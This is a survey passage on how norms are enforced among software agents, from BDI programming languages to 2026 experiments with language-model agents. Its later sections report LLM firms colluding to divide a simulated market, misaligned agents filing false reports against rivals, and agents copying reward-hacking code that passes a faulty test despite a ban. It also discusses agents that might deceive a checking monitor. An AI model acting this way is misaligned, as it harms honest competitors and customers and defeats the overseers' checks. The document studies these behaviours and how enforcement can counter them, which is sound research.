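Yan and colleagues distinguish enforcement by a single authority, by some agents acting as police, and by each agent on itself. An authority can apply the same standard to everyone and keep one record of fines. But Yan and colleagues consider central enforcement impractical in large, widely distributed systems, and sometimes no suitable authority exists. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) points out that nobody can control all the agents on the web, where a single interaction may cross several jurisdictions.

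Agents can also observe things that an authority cannot. In a file-sharing network, only the participants may know who refused to share, and they can give that participant a bad reputation. Reports from peers, which language-model agents can write in plain words, raise the chance of detection without more cameras. However, the agents then need a reason to watch one another and report honestly. If two competing firms share the corridor, each has an incentive to report the other's robots and overlook its own. Noriega and colleagues observe that trading partners rely more often on a third party for enforcement as the stakes rise.

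Punishing also takes effort, so an agent may leave it to others. Yan and colleagues' programming language lets a designer require agents to punish violations and set a sanction for those that don't. In their example, Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she fails and there is no emergency, Bob has two seconds to fine her, and if he doesn't, he faces removal from the system.

The deterrence condition applies to Bob as well. If he loses c by fining Alice, and a monitor that makes no false accusations detects his failure to fine her with probability r, he must lose more than c / r by being removed. Whoever removes Bob may also need an incentive, and adding another enforcer raises the same problem again. The simplest solution is for the platform to apply the last sanction automatically, by closing Bob's account or refusing his messages, so that it does not depend on any agent's willingness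 to act.

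## Agents that decide whether to comply

A fine changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent weighs it against what it would gain by violating the norm. Testerink's simulated drivers made this comparison for one action at a time. An agent with several goals faces a harder decision, because the time it spends complying with a norm may make it miss a goal.

### Where a norm enters the decision

Most designs for such agents start from the BDI model of beliefs, desires and intentions. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, describe the cycle that a BDI agent repeats:

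1. It observes the world and records changes as events.
2. It updates its beliefs.
3. It takes an event, such as a new goal, and looks in its plan library for plans that respond to it.
4. It discards plans whose conditions do not hold.
5. It picks one of the remaining plans and adds it to its intentions.
6. It executes one step of an intention.

An agent that adopts the goal of reaching the east room might find two plans, "walk through now" and "wait for a green light, then walk through". A norm can affect what happens next at four points:

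- Creating goals: an obligation to sweep the west room gives the agent a goal that its own task did not.
- Filtering plans: a ban on entering on red removes "walk through now".
- Ordering intentions: an obligation due soon goes ahead of a delivery due later.
- Blocking single actions: the agent checks each step just before executing it and holds back a forbidden one.

Filtering can remove too much. In an earlier BDI language, Normative AgentSpeak(L), a norm had to cover either one exact instance of a plan or all its instances. A designer who wanted to ban evacuations into any flooded area had to write a norm for each area or ban evacuations altogether. Blocking single actions is more precise but happens late, when the agent may already have carried out part of its plan.

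### Weighing sanctions against goals in N-2APL

*Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents N-2APL, a BDI programming language for agents that can choose to break a norm and accept the sanction. When an organisation imposes an obligation, the agent adopts it as a goal with a deadline. The goal's priority is the importance of avoiding the sanction, so the agent attaches no value to the obligation itself. The agent stores prohibitions separately and rejects any plan that would violate a prohibition of higher priority than the plan's goal.

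The programmer ranks the goals and sanctions and estimates how long each plan takes. Plans that would interfere with one another, such as two that both move the agent, are "atomic", and only one of them can run at a time. Other plans run in parallel.

Suppose an agent in the west room has two goals of its own and one obligation, and is fined five points if it doesn't fulfil the obligation. The plans for all three are atomic, and each of the two rooms has a charger.

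| Task | Time needed | Deadline | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a parcel to the east room | 7 steps | step 12 | 1 (highest) |
| Sweep the west room, or pay the fine | 6 steps | step 10 | 2 |
| Recharge the battery | 8 steps | step 20 | 3 |

The agent considers the tasks in order of priority. It adds each one to a schedule sorted by deadline, provided that every task in the schedule still finishes on time:

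1. Delivery alone would finish in step 7, so the agent accepts it.
2. Sweeping is due earlier and would have to come first. It would finish in step 6 and the delivery in step 13, one step late. The agent rejects sweeping and will pay the fine.
3. Recharging after the delivery would finish in step 15, so the agent accepts it.

If the agent had one more step to deliver the parcel, it would sweep first, deliver in step 13 and have no time to recharge. Its behaviour also depends on how it ranks its obligations and goals. A "social" agent, which ranks all obligations above its own goals, would sweep and recharge but not deliver the parcel. A "selfish" agent ranks its own goals first.

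The schedule is reliable only if the time estimates are accurate, and N-2APL assumes they are fixed and known. Crossing an empty corridor takes seven steps, but the agent that backed out to let an oncoming agent pass did not arrive until step 16. An agent that skipped sweeping to deliver a parcel could therefore miss both deadlines.

Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues built the first implementation, described in *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, and linked it to 2OPL, which imposes the norms and sanctions. They used it for a game in which a truck carrying radioactive waste tries to avoid detection. The truck loses 500 points if it enters a forbidden area. It gives reaching a certain position a higher priority than avoiding this penalty, and dropping part of its load a lower one. It therefore enters the area if that is the only way to reach the position, but does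 not enter to drop its load.

The rankings are not additive. The truck starts with 1,000 points, but it would enter three forbidden areas, with penalties totaling 1,500 points, if it had no other way to reach the position. Alechina and colleagues defend rankings with the example of a reviewer who knows that a late review harms their reputation more at a major conference than at a workshop. The reviewer may still not know whether one late conference review does as much harm as two late workshop reviews.

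### Why N-2APL is so restrictive

Finding the best possible set of plans is NP-complete, as is finding a useful social law, so N-2APL uses a weaker standard. An agent leaves out a feasible plan only if the plan clashes with others of the same or higher priority, or with a prohibition at least as important. If three plans have equal priority and the first clashes with both of the others, the agent may still commit to the first and achieve one goal when it could have achieved two.

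In return, the computing time grows only with the square of the number of plans. Alechina and colleagues prove that this depends on several restrictions:

| Restriction | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Prohibitions never expire | A plan may have to wait until a ban ends |
| A plan is atomic as a whole or not at all | An atomic part may have to wait for earlier parts of its plan |
| Atomic plans can run alongside other plans | The agent must work out which plans to group together |
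| Actions in different plans can run at the same time | A plan's duration depends on which other plans are running |

If every plan can start immediately, sorting plans by deadline finds a workable order whenever one exists. This method is no longer reliable when a plan can start only later, because the agent has to decide whether to leave a gap for it, and the number of combinations grows quickly. An agent that lacks the information to make such decisions may commit to plans it later has to abandon.

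In the corridor, the ban on entering lasts only until the light turns green, but the restriction on prohibitions means an N-2APL agent would treat the ban as permanent. The agent would either enter on red or give up on crossing, although waiting a few steps would be better than either.

### Following norms that nobody foresaw

An N-2APL agent can fulfil an obligation only if its programmer has written a suitable plan. *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) describes a search-and-rescue robot for which this is a problem, because it joins a different team on each deployment. One team may require robots to announce that they have surveyed a room before they go to another. The robot can send messages, but its program for exploring a building doesn't include sending this one.

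Giving the robot a new goal, "announce surveyed rooms", would not ensure that it does so in time. A new rule might not help either, because the existing rule for exploring could send the robot to the next room first. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues instead add a layer between the robot's decision program and its actions. The layer reads norms written in temporal logic and breaks them down into rules about the current step and the next one. For the announcement norm, the rules amount to this:

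- In a surveyed room, the robot has either just made the announcement or is "waiting" to make it.
- While it is waiting, it must not go to another room.

Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, revised the mechanism, which now works as follows in each step:

1. The decision program proposes one or more actions.
2. The layer blocks those that would violate a norm, and the robot performs one of the others.
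3. If the layer has blocked them all, it looks for any other action that the robot can perform and that complies with every norm. Doing nothing for one step counts as an action.
4. If there is no such action, the robot stops.

When the decision program proposes going to the next room, the layer blocks the move and the robot can make the announcement instead. The robot could also do nothing indefinitely, because the norm does not require it to leave the room eventually. The 2013 version inserted only actions that a norm called for, which kept the robot closer to its original program but left it stuck in more situations.

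In the architecture of van Riemsdijk and colleagues, a separate component decides whether to adopt or reject each norm, and the layer then carries out the adopted ones. The layer also cannot choose which norm to break when norms conflict. For example, a patient's family may want a care robot to leave the room as soon as they enter, while the doctor wants it to hold a device when asked. If the family enters just as the doctor asks, every available action violates one of the norms, so the robot stops and violates both.

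Van Riemsdijk and colleagues call it weak compliance if an agent never takes a forbidden step but may stop like this, and strong compliance if it never has to stop. They prove that any agent complies strongly with each of these sets of norms:

- norms that only forbid actions;
- obligations that never apply at the same time, and apply only when the agent can perform the action;
- norms that require one action before another.

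An agent can comply strongly and still get nothing done, as the deadlocked agents in the corridor do when they comply with a ban on stepping forward. The layer also checks only the next step, so it can let an agent walk into a conflict that looking a little further ahead would have avoided.

### Simulating a plan before choosing it

νBDI (pronounced roughly "new BDI"), the design of Meneguzzi and colleagues, looks further ahead. The agent simulates every plan that fits the situation, counts the norms it would fulfil and violate, and chooses the plan with the highest score. The norms have conditions that activate and end them, and they can limit the details of an action. In a flood, for example, emergency crews must come from nearby. If the flooded area has the number X, that means an area numbered from X + 1 to X + 3. With this constraint, one norm covers every area.

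In their example, area 1 floods. The agent has to isolate it, evacuate the people to a second area and send a crew from a third. A norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area. All the other areas are safe at the start, but isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe. An agent that checked the norm only against the current state would miss this. The simulation gives the following scores:

| Evacuate to | Crew from | Ban on unsafe areas | Obligation to send a nearby crew | Score |
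|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | violated | violated | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | fulfilled | fulfilled | 2 |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |

The general formula for a plan's utility is:

U = B + f · w_f − v · w_v

Here B is the value of the goals the plan achieves, f and v are the numbers of norms it fulfils and violates, and w_f and w_v are the weights of a fulfilment and a violation. The table uses B = 0 and weights of 1, so the agent evacuates people to area 3 and sends the crew from area 4. If a critically ill person could survive only the short trip to area 2, and this added 3 to the value of going there, the first two plans would score 3 and the agent would violate the ban.

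Unlike N-2APL's rankings, these values are added together, so several small benefits can outweigh a serious violation. The simple formula also gives every violation the same weight, although a designer would probably want a collision to count for more than a missed deadline. The simulation assumes that actions always succeed and that plans run one after another. In the corridor, an oncoming agent could make the prediction wrong after a single step.

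### Letting a human choose the mode

In N-2APL and νBDI, the programmer sets the agent's attitude to norms in advance. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) describes agents whose attitude to norms a human controller can change during a run, for instance when a rescue becomes urgent.

They write norms in AOPL, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, which Gelfond and Lobo introduced in 2008. An AOPL rule states whether the agent has permission to perform an action, or an obligation to perform it or refrain from it, and under what conditions. Rules can be strict or hold only "normally", and a preference statement settles which of two "normal" rules wins. This strict rule forbids a mining robot to collect silver before gold:

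obl(¬collect(silver)) **if** ¬has_ore(gold)

Software translates the rules into a logic program, and a solver then searches for a plan. The translation separates actions that the policy permits, actions that it forbids and actions that it does not mention. The agent's three modes treat these differently:

- Safe: the agent never violates the policy and prefers actions with explicit permission, even if the plan becomes longer.
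- Normal: the agent never violates the policy but prefers a short plan.
- Risky: the agent ignores the policy and takes the shortest plan, without going out of its way to break rules.

The mining robot moves between nine locations and has to collect gold, silver and iron, in that order. In Safe mode it may enter only low-risk locations, and in Normal mode it may also enter medium-risk ones. In one scenario, its plan had 14 steps in Safe mode, 12 in Normal mode and 7 in Risky mode. When the controller switched from Safe to Normal at step 3 and to Risky at step 7, the robot needed 10 steps.

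After each switch, the robot replans from that point. It does not judge its earlier actions by the new mode, just as new laws usually do not apply to past conduct. It also does not expect further switches. In another scenario, the robot in Safe mode collects the gold and then waits, because the silver is in a medium-risk location. It moves on only if the controller changes the mode.

Glaze and Inclezan tested 10 mining scenarios and 14 from an earlier "room" domain. In the mining scenarios, planning was slowest in Safe mode and fastest in Risky mode, taking 1.7 and 0.2 seconds in one case. They report the same pattern for the room scenarios, but their figures show it in only 8 of the 14. Planning in the room scenarios took about 7 to 10 seconds without a mode change and 13 to 16 seconds with one, because each change requires a new search. Six people who tried the software rated the ease of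 changing modes 5 out of 5.

These tests do not show whether switching modes leads to better outcomes. Risky mode also isn't selective about which norms the robot violates. An emergency might justify entering a high-risk location, but the robot then also collects the ores in the wrong order. An explicit exception to one norm would leave the others in force.

### Simulating people who bend the rules

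In a simulation of society, realistic violations are part of the result. Pastrav and Dignum, in *Norms in social simulation*, give an example from Norway, which introduced fishing quotas in 1990 to protect its cod. Many small-scale fishers had followed a norm of fishing only enough to pay their debts and living costs, so they fished less as they paid off their boats. Under the new policy, they risked losing access to the fishery if they did not use their whole quota. Some who had fished for one or two seasons began to fish all year.

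A model in which every fisher maximises profit would miss this effect. Pastrav and Dignum therefore extend the BDI model with separate components for norms and policies. An agent always follows a norm it has internalised. It also follows other norms unless they conflict with its goals, in which case it weighs the consequences of complying against those of the punishment. An agent never internalises a policy, so it always considers whether to break one, given the chance of getting caught.

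With these rules, the quota affects two types of fisher differently:

| Fisher's goal | Before the quota | After the quota |
|---|---|---|
| Pay off debts | Follows the norm and fishes less over time | Drops the norm and fishes the full quota |
| Maximise profit | Ignores the norm and fishes as much as possible | Fishes less, to keep access to the fishery |

Total fishing by small boats falls only if the profit-seekers cut back by more than the others add. According to Pastrav and Dignum, that did not happen in the real fishery.

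People also circumvent norms by keeping to the wording while defeating the purpose. For example, an agent that has to leave the corridor within twenty steps could step out into the room and straight back in, restarting the count. In *Modeling Norms for Social Simulations*, a doctoral thesis from Umeå University, Kammler (2025) argues that earlier models neglected such behaviour because they treated norms only as restrictions. Kammler's agents each have their own perspective on a norm and reason about what it would mean for their needs and values. They can then obey, circumvent or violate it.

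These agents vary how much they deliberate. In a familiar situation they act out of habit, and if their usual action is impossible they look for an alternative. A change in the norms triggers the most complex reasoning. Kammler applies the design to restaurant owners and their guests in three scenarios: without the norm, with agents that can only obey it, and with agents that can respond in different ways. Comparing the last two scenarios shows the effect of letting agents circumvent or violate the norm.

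*Norms, obligation, and enforcement*, a tutorial for the simulation platform GAMA, uses a much simpler mechanism. Each agent has an obedience value between 0 and 1, which the program derives from its personality. An agent follows a norm or law if its obedience is above that rule's threshold. In the tutorial's example, a law obliges gold miners to collect gold when they know of a mine. An obedient miner stops what it is doing and takes one piece at a time, while others may take three, which is illegal. There is also a social norm of telling friends where the mines are, but some miners lie about it.

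GAMA checks compliance when one agent perceives another. A miner likes another miner a little more or less depending on whether the other shares information. A police officer fines miners five units of gold for breaking the law and three for failing to meet the obligation, and rewards them with two for fulfilling it. A fine for breaking the law also lowers that miner's threshold to zero, so the miner obeys from then on. Until then, the size of the fine doesn't affect whether the miner obeys, so a miner with an obedience of 0.4 ignores a law with a threshold of 0.5 whether the fine is 5 units or 500.

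### Rich deliberation or large populations

Modellers disagree about how much reasoning such agents need. According to Pastrav and Dignum, the prevailing view in social simulation is that agents should be as simple as possible. Each extra component needs data to calibrate it, makes the results harder to interpret, and takes computing time. If each of 10,000 agents needed 1.4 seconds to make a plan, as Glaze and Inclezan's robot did in one Normal-mode test, one round of planning would take almost four hours on a single processor.

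Critics reply that in a very simple model the programmer builds in the behaviour that the simulation is supposed to explain. A modeller who knows what happened in Norway could reproduce it with the rule "use the whole quota", but that rule would not help predict how the same fishers would respond to a different policy.

Pastrav and Dignum aim for moderate complexity by leaving out personal values and, for now, enforcement by other agents. They describe their design as light enough for large populations, but they worked through the fishing example by reasoning and did not measure how computing time grows with population size. Another way to save computing time is Kammler's approach, which reserves complex reasoning for changes in the norms. Richer agents would justify their added complexity if they predicted the response to a new policy better than simple ones when tested on data that neither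 model had seen.

### Whether an agent free to violate norms is under control

To an engineer, the freedom to violate norms looks like a defect. Shoham and Tennenholtz's social laws guarantee that every agent can reach its goals, but only if all the others obey. If a robot ranks its delivery above the fine for entering a corridor on red, it may meet another robot there that relied on the green light. The engineer cannot predict when this will happen without knowing the first robot's current goals and priorities.

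The usual reply is that agents need judgement because nobody can foresee every case. Meneguzzi and colleagues describe autonomous vehicles at a disaster site that break their traffic rules to reach a critically ill survivor, and consider this desirable. Strict obedience also has dangers, as when the care robot stops and fails both the family and the doctor.

However, N-2APL and νBDI agents exercise less judgement than this reply suggests, because they apply rankings or weights that someone chose beforehand. A truck that accepts a loss of 500 points to enter a forbidden area will do so whether the ban is part of a game or protects children playing there, unless the programmer has ranked the two bans differently.

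Defenders of such agents would have to test them in situations that nobody considered when setting the priorities. They would need to show that breaking norms led to better results than obeying them, for the other agents as well as the violator, and that the agents seldom broke norms in ordinary conditions. The truck and flood examples show only that the mechanisms work as designed.

Defenders of strict obedience would have to show that, in the same situations, waiting or stopping does little harm or a human can grant an exception in time. This is more plausible when a parcel is late than when an injured person is in the corridor. The case for strict obedience can also differ from norm to norm, so a designer could regiment the ban on collisions but let agents decide whether to meet the deadline for leaving the corridor.

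## Norms in plain language for language-model agents

A programmer can give a language-model agent one of the corridor's norms as a sentence: "If you are heading east and meet someone in the corridor, back out." The sentence goes into the prompt, the text the model reads before it chooses an action. Nobody has to translate it into temporal logic or break it into directives. The model may also handle cases the sentence does not mention. If the other robot has broken down, for example, the agent might work out that backing away serves no purpose and report the blockage. The directive-driven agent that kept stepping between cells 1 and 2 could not do that.

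When a norm is written in plain language, the programmer no longer knows how it enters the agent's decision. An N-2APL agent weighs a fine against its goals using a priority order that someone wrote down. A language model's order of priorities, if it has a stable one, comes from its training and from everything else in the prompt. The wording of a norm can also be ambiguous. "Meet" could mean seeing an oncoming agent three cells away or standing face to face with it. If the prompt also asks for fast delivery, the programmer can't be sure which instruction the model will follow when the two conflict.

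### How much the wording matters

Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, compared several ways of giving an agent the same rule. The agent works for one organisation and holds a restricted file that needs a specialist's attention. Sending the file to an outside specialist earns 10 points, but the rule forbids this without approval. Getting approval first earns 9 points. Keeping the work inside the organisation earns between 2 and 10, depending on the run. Each version of the rule went through 384 runs, divided among four models:

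| What governs the agent | Runs with a violation | Runs completed within the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Brief written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that checks the file's current permission | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that checks the original permission | 0 | 367 |

The detailed rule included an explanation that converting a file to another format does not lift its restrictions. No agent that read the rule tried to break it, although zero violations in 384 runs is compatible with a true rate of almost 1%. Adding the file's original permission to the prompt made the result slightly worse, which would have been hard to predict from reading the two texts.

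The two guards are programs that block forbidden transfers, so they regiment the rule. One guard checked the original permission. It stopped attempts in 51 runs, and in 44 of those the agent then finished the task by a permitted route. The other guard relied on a permission that the agent could change by converting the file. All 22 of its failures happened this way, 18 of them with DeepSeek V3.2.

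Only one model makes decisions in each of these runs, so they show how an agent treats a written norm when it acts alone. To comply, the agent had to give up only one point out of ten for approval.

### Agents whose decision mechanism nobody designed

Anagnou and Salge (2026) argue in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that research on normative multi-agent systems does not carry over to language models. Researchers in that field usually say a norm has emerged once a fixed share of the population, anywhere from 35% to 100%, has adopted a behaviour through a mechanism such as learning or punishment. They know the mechanism because they build the agents, but with a language model, as with an animal, the researcher may not know what produces the behaviour.

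The objection applies to designs like N-2APL and to Testerink's drivers, whose attitude to fines is a number in the program. It applies less to the software that enforces norms. AMELI's governors and the 2OPL program did not inspect an agent's internals, and the 2006 definition of a normative system assumed nothing about them. The objection partly applies to fines. A monitor can fine any agent, but the condition for deterrence assumes that the agent acts as if it minds losing points.

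Anagnou and Salge propose to detect norms from behaviour alone, with three tests:

1. Do the agents become more alike in what they do?
2. If the experimenter removes the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another, does the regularity disappear?
3. If the experimenter runs the system again under similar conditions, can it settle on a different regularity?

Suppose eastbound agents end up giving way in the corridor. If they never needed pressure from other agents to do so, and still give way when no agent can affect anything another cares about, the habit comes from the layout or the model's training. If eastbound agents give way in every run, the group did not choose between two workable arrangements.

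The naming experiments in which groups of language models settled on shared words pass all three tests, but the third test fails when the population is large enough. Pairs of agents from a population of 24 each picked a name, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not, and different runs settled on different names. Anagnou and Salge cite a follow-up by Flint and colleagues in which populations above a certain size always settled on the same word, because small preferences that the models had acquired in training decided the outcome. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

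The experimenters prompted each agent to maximise its points. Anagnou and Salge distinguish stakes set in a prompt, which last only while the text is there, from stakes that come from a model's training, such as a tendency to agree with the majority. When the experimenter supplies the stake, the results largely follow from the payoffs and reveal little about how the model would behave without them. An agent may also apologise and promise to improve after a sanction, then do the same thing again. A monitor should therefore look at what agents do after a fine and ignore what they write about it.

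### A written ban and a system of fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares a norm stated in the prompt with enforcement in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, make the same two products. In every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. A product's price falls as the firms' combined output of it rises. The firms cannot talk to each other, but they see past quantities, prices and profits, and they keep notes from round to round.

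The experiment replicates an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, whose numbers show why collusion pays. The price of a product was

P = 100 − Q/2

where Q is the total quantity. In one version, the first firm could make product A for 40 per unit and B for 50, and the second firm had the opposite costs. If each firm does the best it can against the other, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about 1,444 per round. If each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and leaves the other to its rival, it earns 1,800. Dividing the market in this way is therefore worth about 356 per round to each firm.

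Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested three regimes. In the first, the firms had no rules beyond the market's own. In the second, the prompt contained a written ban on collusion, market division and restricting output. The third used a governance graph, a public file that lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as "active" and can move to "warning", "fined" and "suspended", with routes back for firms that improve. Two programs apply the graph:

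- The Oracle detects possible collusion. It applies fixed thresholds to the public market data and does not use a language model. It looks for firms that change their output in the same direction at once, quantities that stay unusually similar, products dominated by one firm, and firms that specialise in one product.
- The Controller enforces the rules. It checks that the graph permits a move, applies the sanction and records it in a log that nobody can alter.

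Fines rise from 35% to 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars. A firm earns a credit towards lower fines after two rounds of improvement. A suspended firm produces nothing for several rounds. Apart from suspension, the Controller never changes a firm's decision, so the graph relies more on sanctions than on regimentation.

As with the fine for entering on red, a fine deters only if the expected loss outweighs the gain. With Lin and colleagues' numbers, a 35% fine costs a firm 630 in a round of perfect market division, so the chance of being fined must be at least 56% to outweigh the gain of 356. With a 100% fine, a 20% chance is enough.

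The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against itself and each of the others, for a total of six configurations. Each configuration ran 15 times per regime, for 90 runs per regime. The experiment scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) by combining how far the firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, both relative to competition.

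| Outcome | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion (tier 3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean tier, GPT-5 Mini against itself | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Mean tier, Grok-4 Fast against itself | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |

The graph lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. The written ban did not reliably improve results, since it lowered the tier for some models and raised it for others. But the fines did not deter collusion from the outset. In 81 of the 90 runs, at least one firm received a warning or worse, and the Controller imposed 427 fines in all. The firms seem mostly to have changed their behavior after sanctions began.

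### What produced the improvement

It is less clear which part of the third regime worked. In every round, each firm received a notice that listed its own status, its rival's status and any penalties, and advised it to diversify across products. A firm that followed this advice regardless of the fines would have produced the same result as one that acted to avoid them. Learning that its rival was under review may also have affected a firm's behavior. Separating these effects would require one regime with the same notices but no fines, and another with fines but no advice.

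Two of the Oracle's four signals also measure the same things as the collusion scale, so a firm that learned to stay below the Oracle's thresholds would move down the scale whether or not its customers benefited. The scale detects market division, which does not always harm customers. Lin and colleagues' firms often ended up making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. This split counts as severe collusion on the scale because the firms specialise more than three times as much as under competition. But with 85 units of each product on the market, the price would be 57.50, compared with 63.33 under competition.

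Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that prohibitions in a prompt do not reliably constrain agents under pressure to optimise. In *Institutional AI*, a theoretical companion paper with the same main title, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that safety has to come from the incentives around agents, because agents that behave well alone can still drift into collusion together. No agent broke Abdullah X's detailed rule, which counts against the strongest version of this view.

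The two written rules differed in ways that could explain the different results. Abdullah X's rule concerned one recognisable act and left a permitted alternative that earned almost as much. The ban in the market concerned a pattern that builds up over many rounds. It also required each firm to choose the quantities that maximised its own profit, while each firm's costs favoured one of the products. A written norm may be enough where violations are easy to recognise and agents lose little by complying, but neither experiment varied both conditions.

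*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) put language models into government roles under three systems of authority. Its results suggest that rule-breaking may depend less on the model than on the institution around it. Changing the incentives may not undo a habit, though. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents that had learned to collude for a reward kept colluding after being told that the reward had stopped, even when the prompt no longer included an instruction to maximise reward. This conflicts with a simple theory of deterrence, which would predict that collusion stops when it is no longer rewarded, but the test was exploratory and used a single model with 15 starting histories.

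### Agents that report their competitors

The Oracle could see every quantity and price. On an open platform, where agents exchange posts and messages, the operator may depend on reports from the agents themselves. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied what happens when some of those agents are dishonest. They built three environments:

- Social media: agents advertise products and compete for the votes of simulated users.
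- Chatbots: agents answer the same request in pairs, and simulated users choose the better answer.
- Fishing: agents share a lake whose fish population recovers slowly and can collapse.

The norms came from real policies, such as advertising standards that ban deceptive claims. Every agent's prompt included them, and agents could report each other for violations. The platform could respond by removing an agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the run.

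Half the agents were misaligned, in one of four ways. For one version, Ye and Steinhardt trained the underlying model on bad advice and insecure computer code, neither of which was related to advertising or fishing. For the other three, they used prompts that ranged from telling the agent to win at all costs to explicitly telling it to use reports as a weapon. Testing each of the four versions in three environments gave 12 settings.

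The first mechanism tested removed every agent that anyone reported. The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code broke the norms more often than the good agents. In the social media and chatbot environments, they also filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained them to. The mechanism removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing environment, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate. The likely reason is that removing any competitor helps an advertiser, whereas a fisher benefits most from removing whoever overfishes. These results support the worry about two firms that share a corridor, each with an incentive to report the other's robots.

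The four other mechanisms check reports with a small language model before removing anyone. Two of them also keep a reputation for each agent, based on its past reports. When one agent reports another, the reporter's reputation counts towards a total for the accused agent. The platform checks the accusation only once the total reaches 2/3. If v is the number of an agent's reports that the check confirmed and f the number it rejected, the agent's reputation under the simpler mechanism, RepVote, is

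ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

The numbers 2 and 1 (which add up to the 3) are the prior. They give a new agent a reputation of 2/3, so its first report is enough to trigger a check. EscRepVote makes each false report cost more than the one before:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

An agent with one valid report and two false ones has a reputation of 3/6 = 0.50 under RepVote. Under EscRepVote with k = 3, its reputation is 3 / (4 + 3 × 3) = 3/13 ≈ 0.23. Two reports from such agents would trigger a check under RepVote, while EscRepVote would require three.

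The difference grows if the agent tries to repair its reputation. With two false reports on its record, it needs four valid ones to get back to 2/3 under RepVote, and 18 under EscRepVote. EscRepVote therefore makes it harder to hide false reports among true ones. It also penalizes an honest agent just as much if the checking model wrongly contradicts it twice, but that agent loses only influence and stays on the platform.

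Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by how many violators it removed for each compliant agent it removed by mistake. Removing agents at random would score 1.

| Mechanism | What it does with a report | Settings where it scored best | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes the accused | 0 of 12 | 0.74 |
| Checked | Removes the accused if the check confirms the report | 2 of 12 | 0.92 |
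| Backfire | As Checked, but removes the reporter if the check rejects the report | 5 of 12 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | Checks once the reporters' reputations add up to 2/3 | 1 of 12 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | As RepVote, with growing penalties for false reports | 4 of 12 | 1.77 |

Backfire came first most often, mainly where the prompt told bad agents to abuse reports, because agents that file many false reports soon get removed. With the chatbots that Ye and Steinhardt trained on bad data, Backfire did worse than chance, since it also removed honest agents for single mistakes. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77, so it would suit a designer who does not know what kind of bad agent to expect. In 8 settings it also needed less checking than the Checked mechanism.

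The populations were fixed, and each agent was either good or bad. On a real platform, an agent with a ruined reputation could come back under a new name and start again at 2/3. Removal was the only sanction. Ye and Steinhardt point out that a sophisticated agent might learn to deceive the checking model. Another language model decided which agents had really broken the norms. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81% to 89% of the agents, so the scores contain some error.

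### Cheating that spreads

The misaligned agents in these environments had bad training data or bad instructions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that standard models with a clear norm in the prompt can also start breaking it after seeing other agents do so. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The prompt forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

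Working alone, 7% of the agents cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which a program labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. Agents cheated 4% of the time when they saw only honest work in the record, and 94% of the time when they saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

Many more agents cheated when they read a sentence stating that the program labels code as accepted if it passes the visible tests. With an empty record, and so no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents that read the sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that did not read it. The sentence does not permit cheating, and the prompt still banned it. A designer could easily include such a sentence as a neutral description of how the system works.

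Catching the cheat helped less than one might expect:

| What agents saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Accepted cheat | 96% |
| Accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| Cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and almost always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from two experiments, so the last figure is not strictly comparable with the others. Even so, the second row is evidence against deterrence, because agents that learned of another agent's punishment still mostly copied its cheat. Vaid offers two explanations. The label may act as permission, which would explain why it matters. Or agents may learn from the cheat a method that works when honest solutions fail, which would explain why many copy even a rejected cheat. If the second explanation is right, a platform should remove rejected work from the record as well as label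 it, but Vaid has not tested this.

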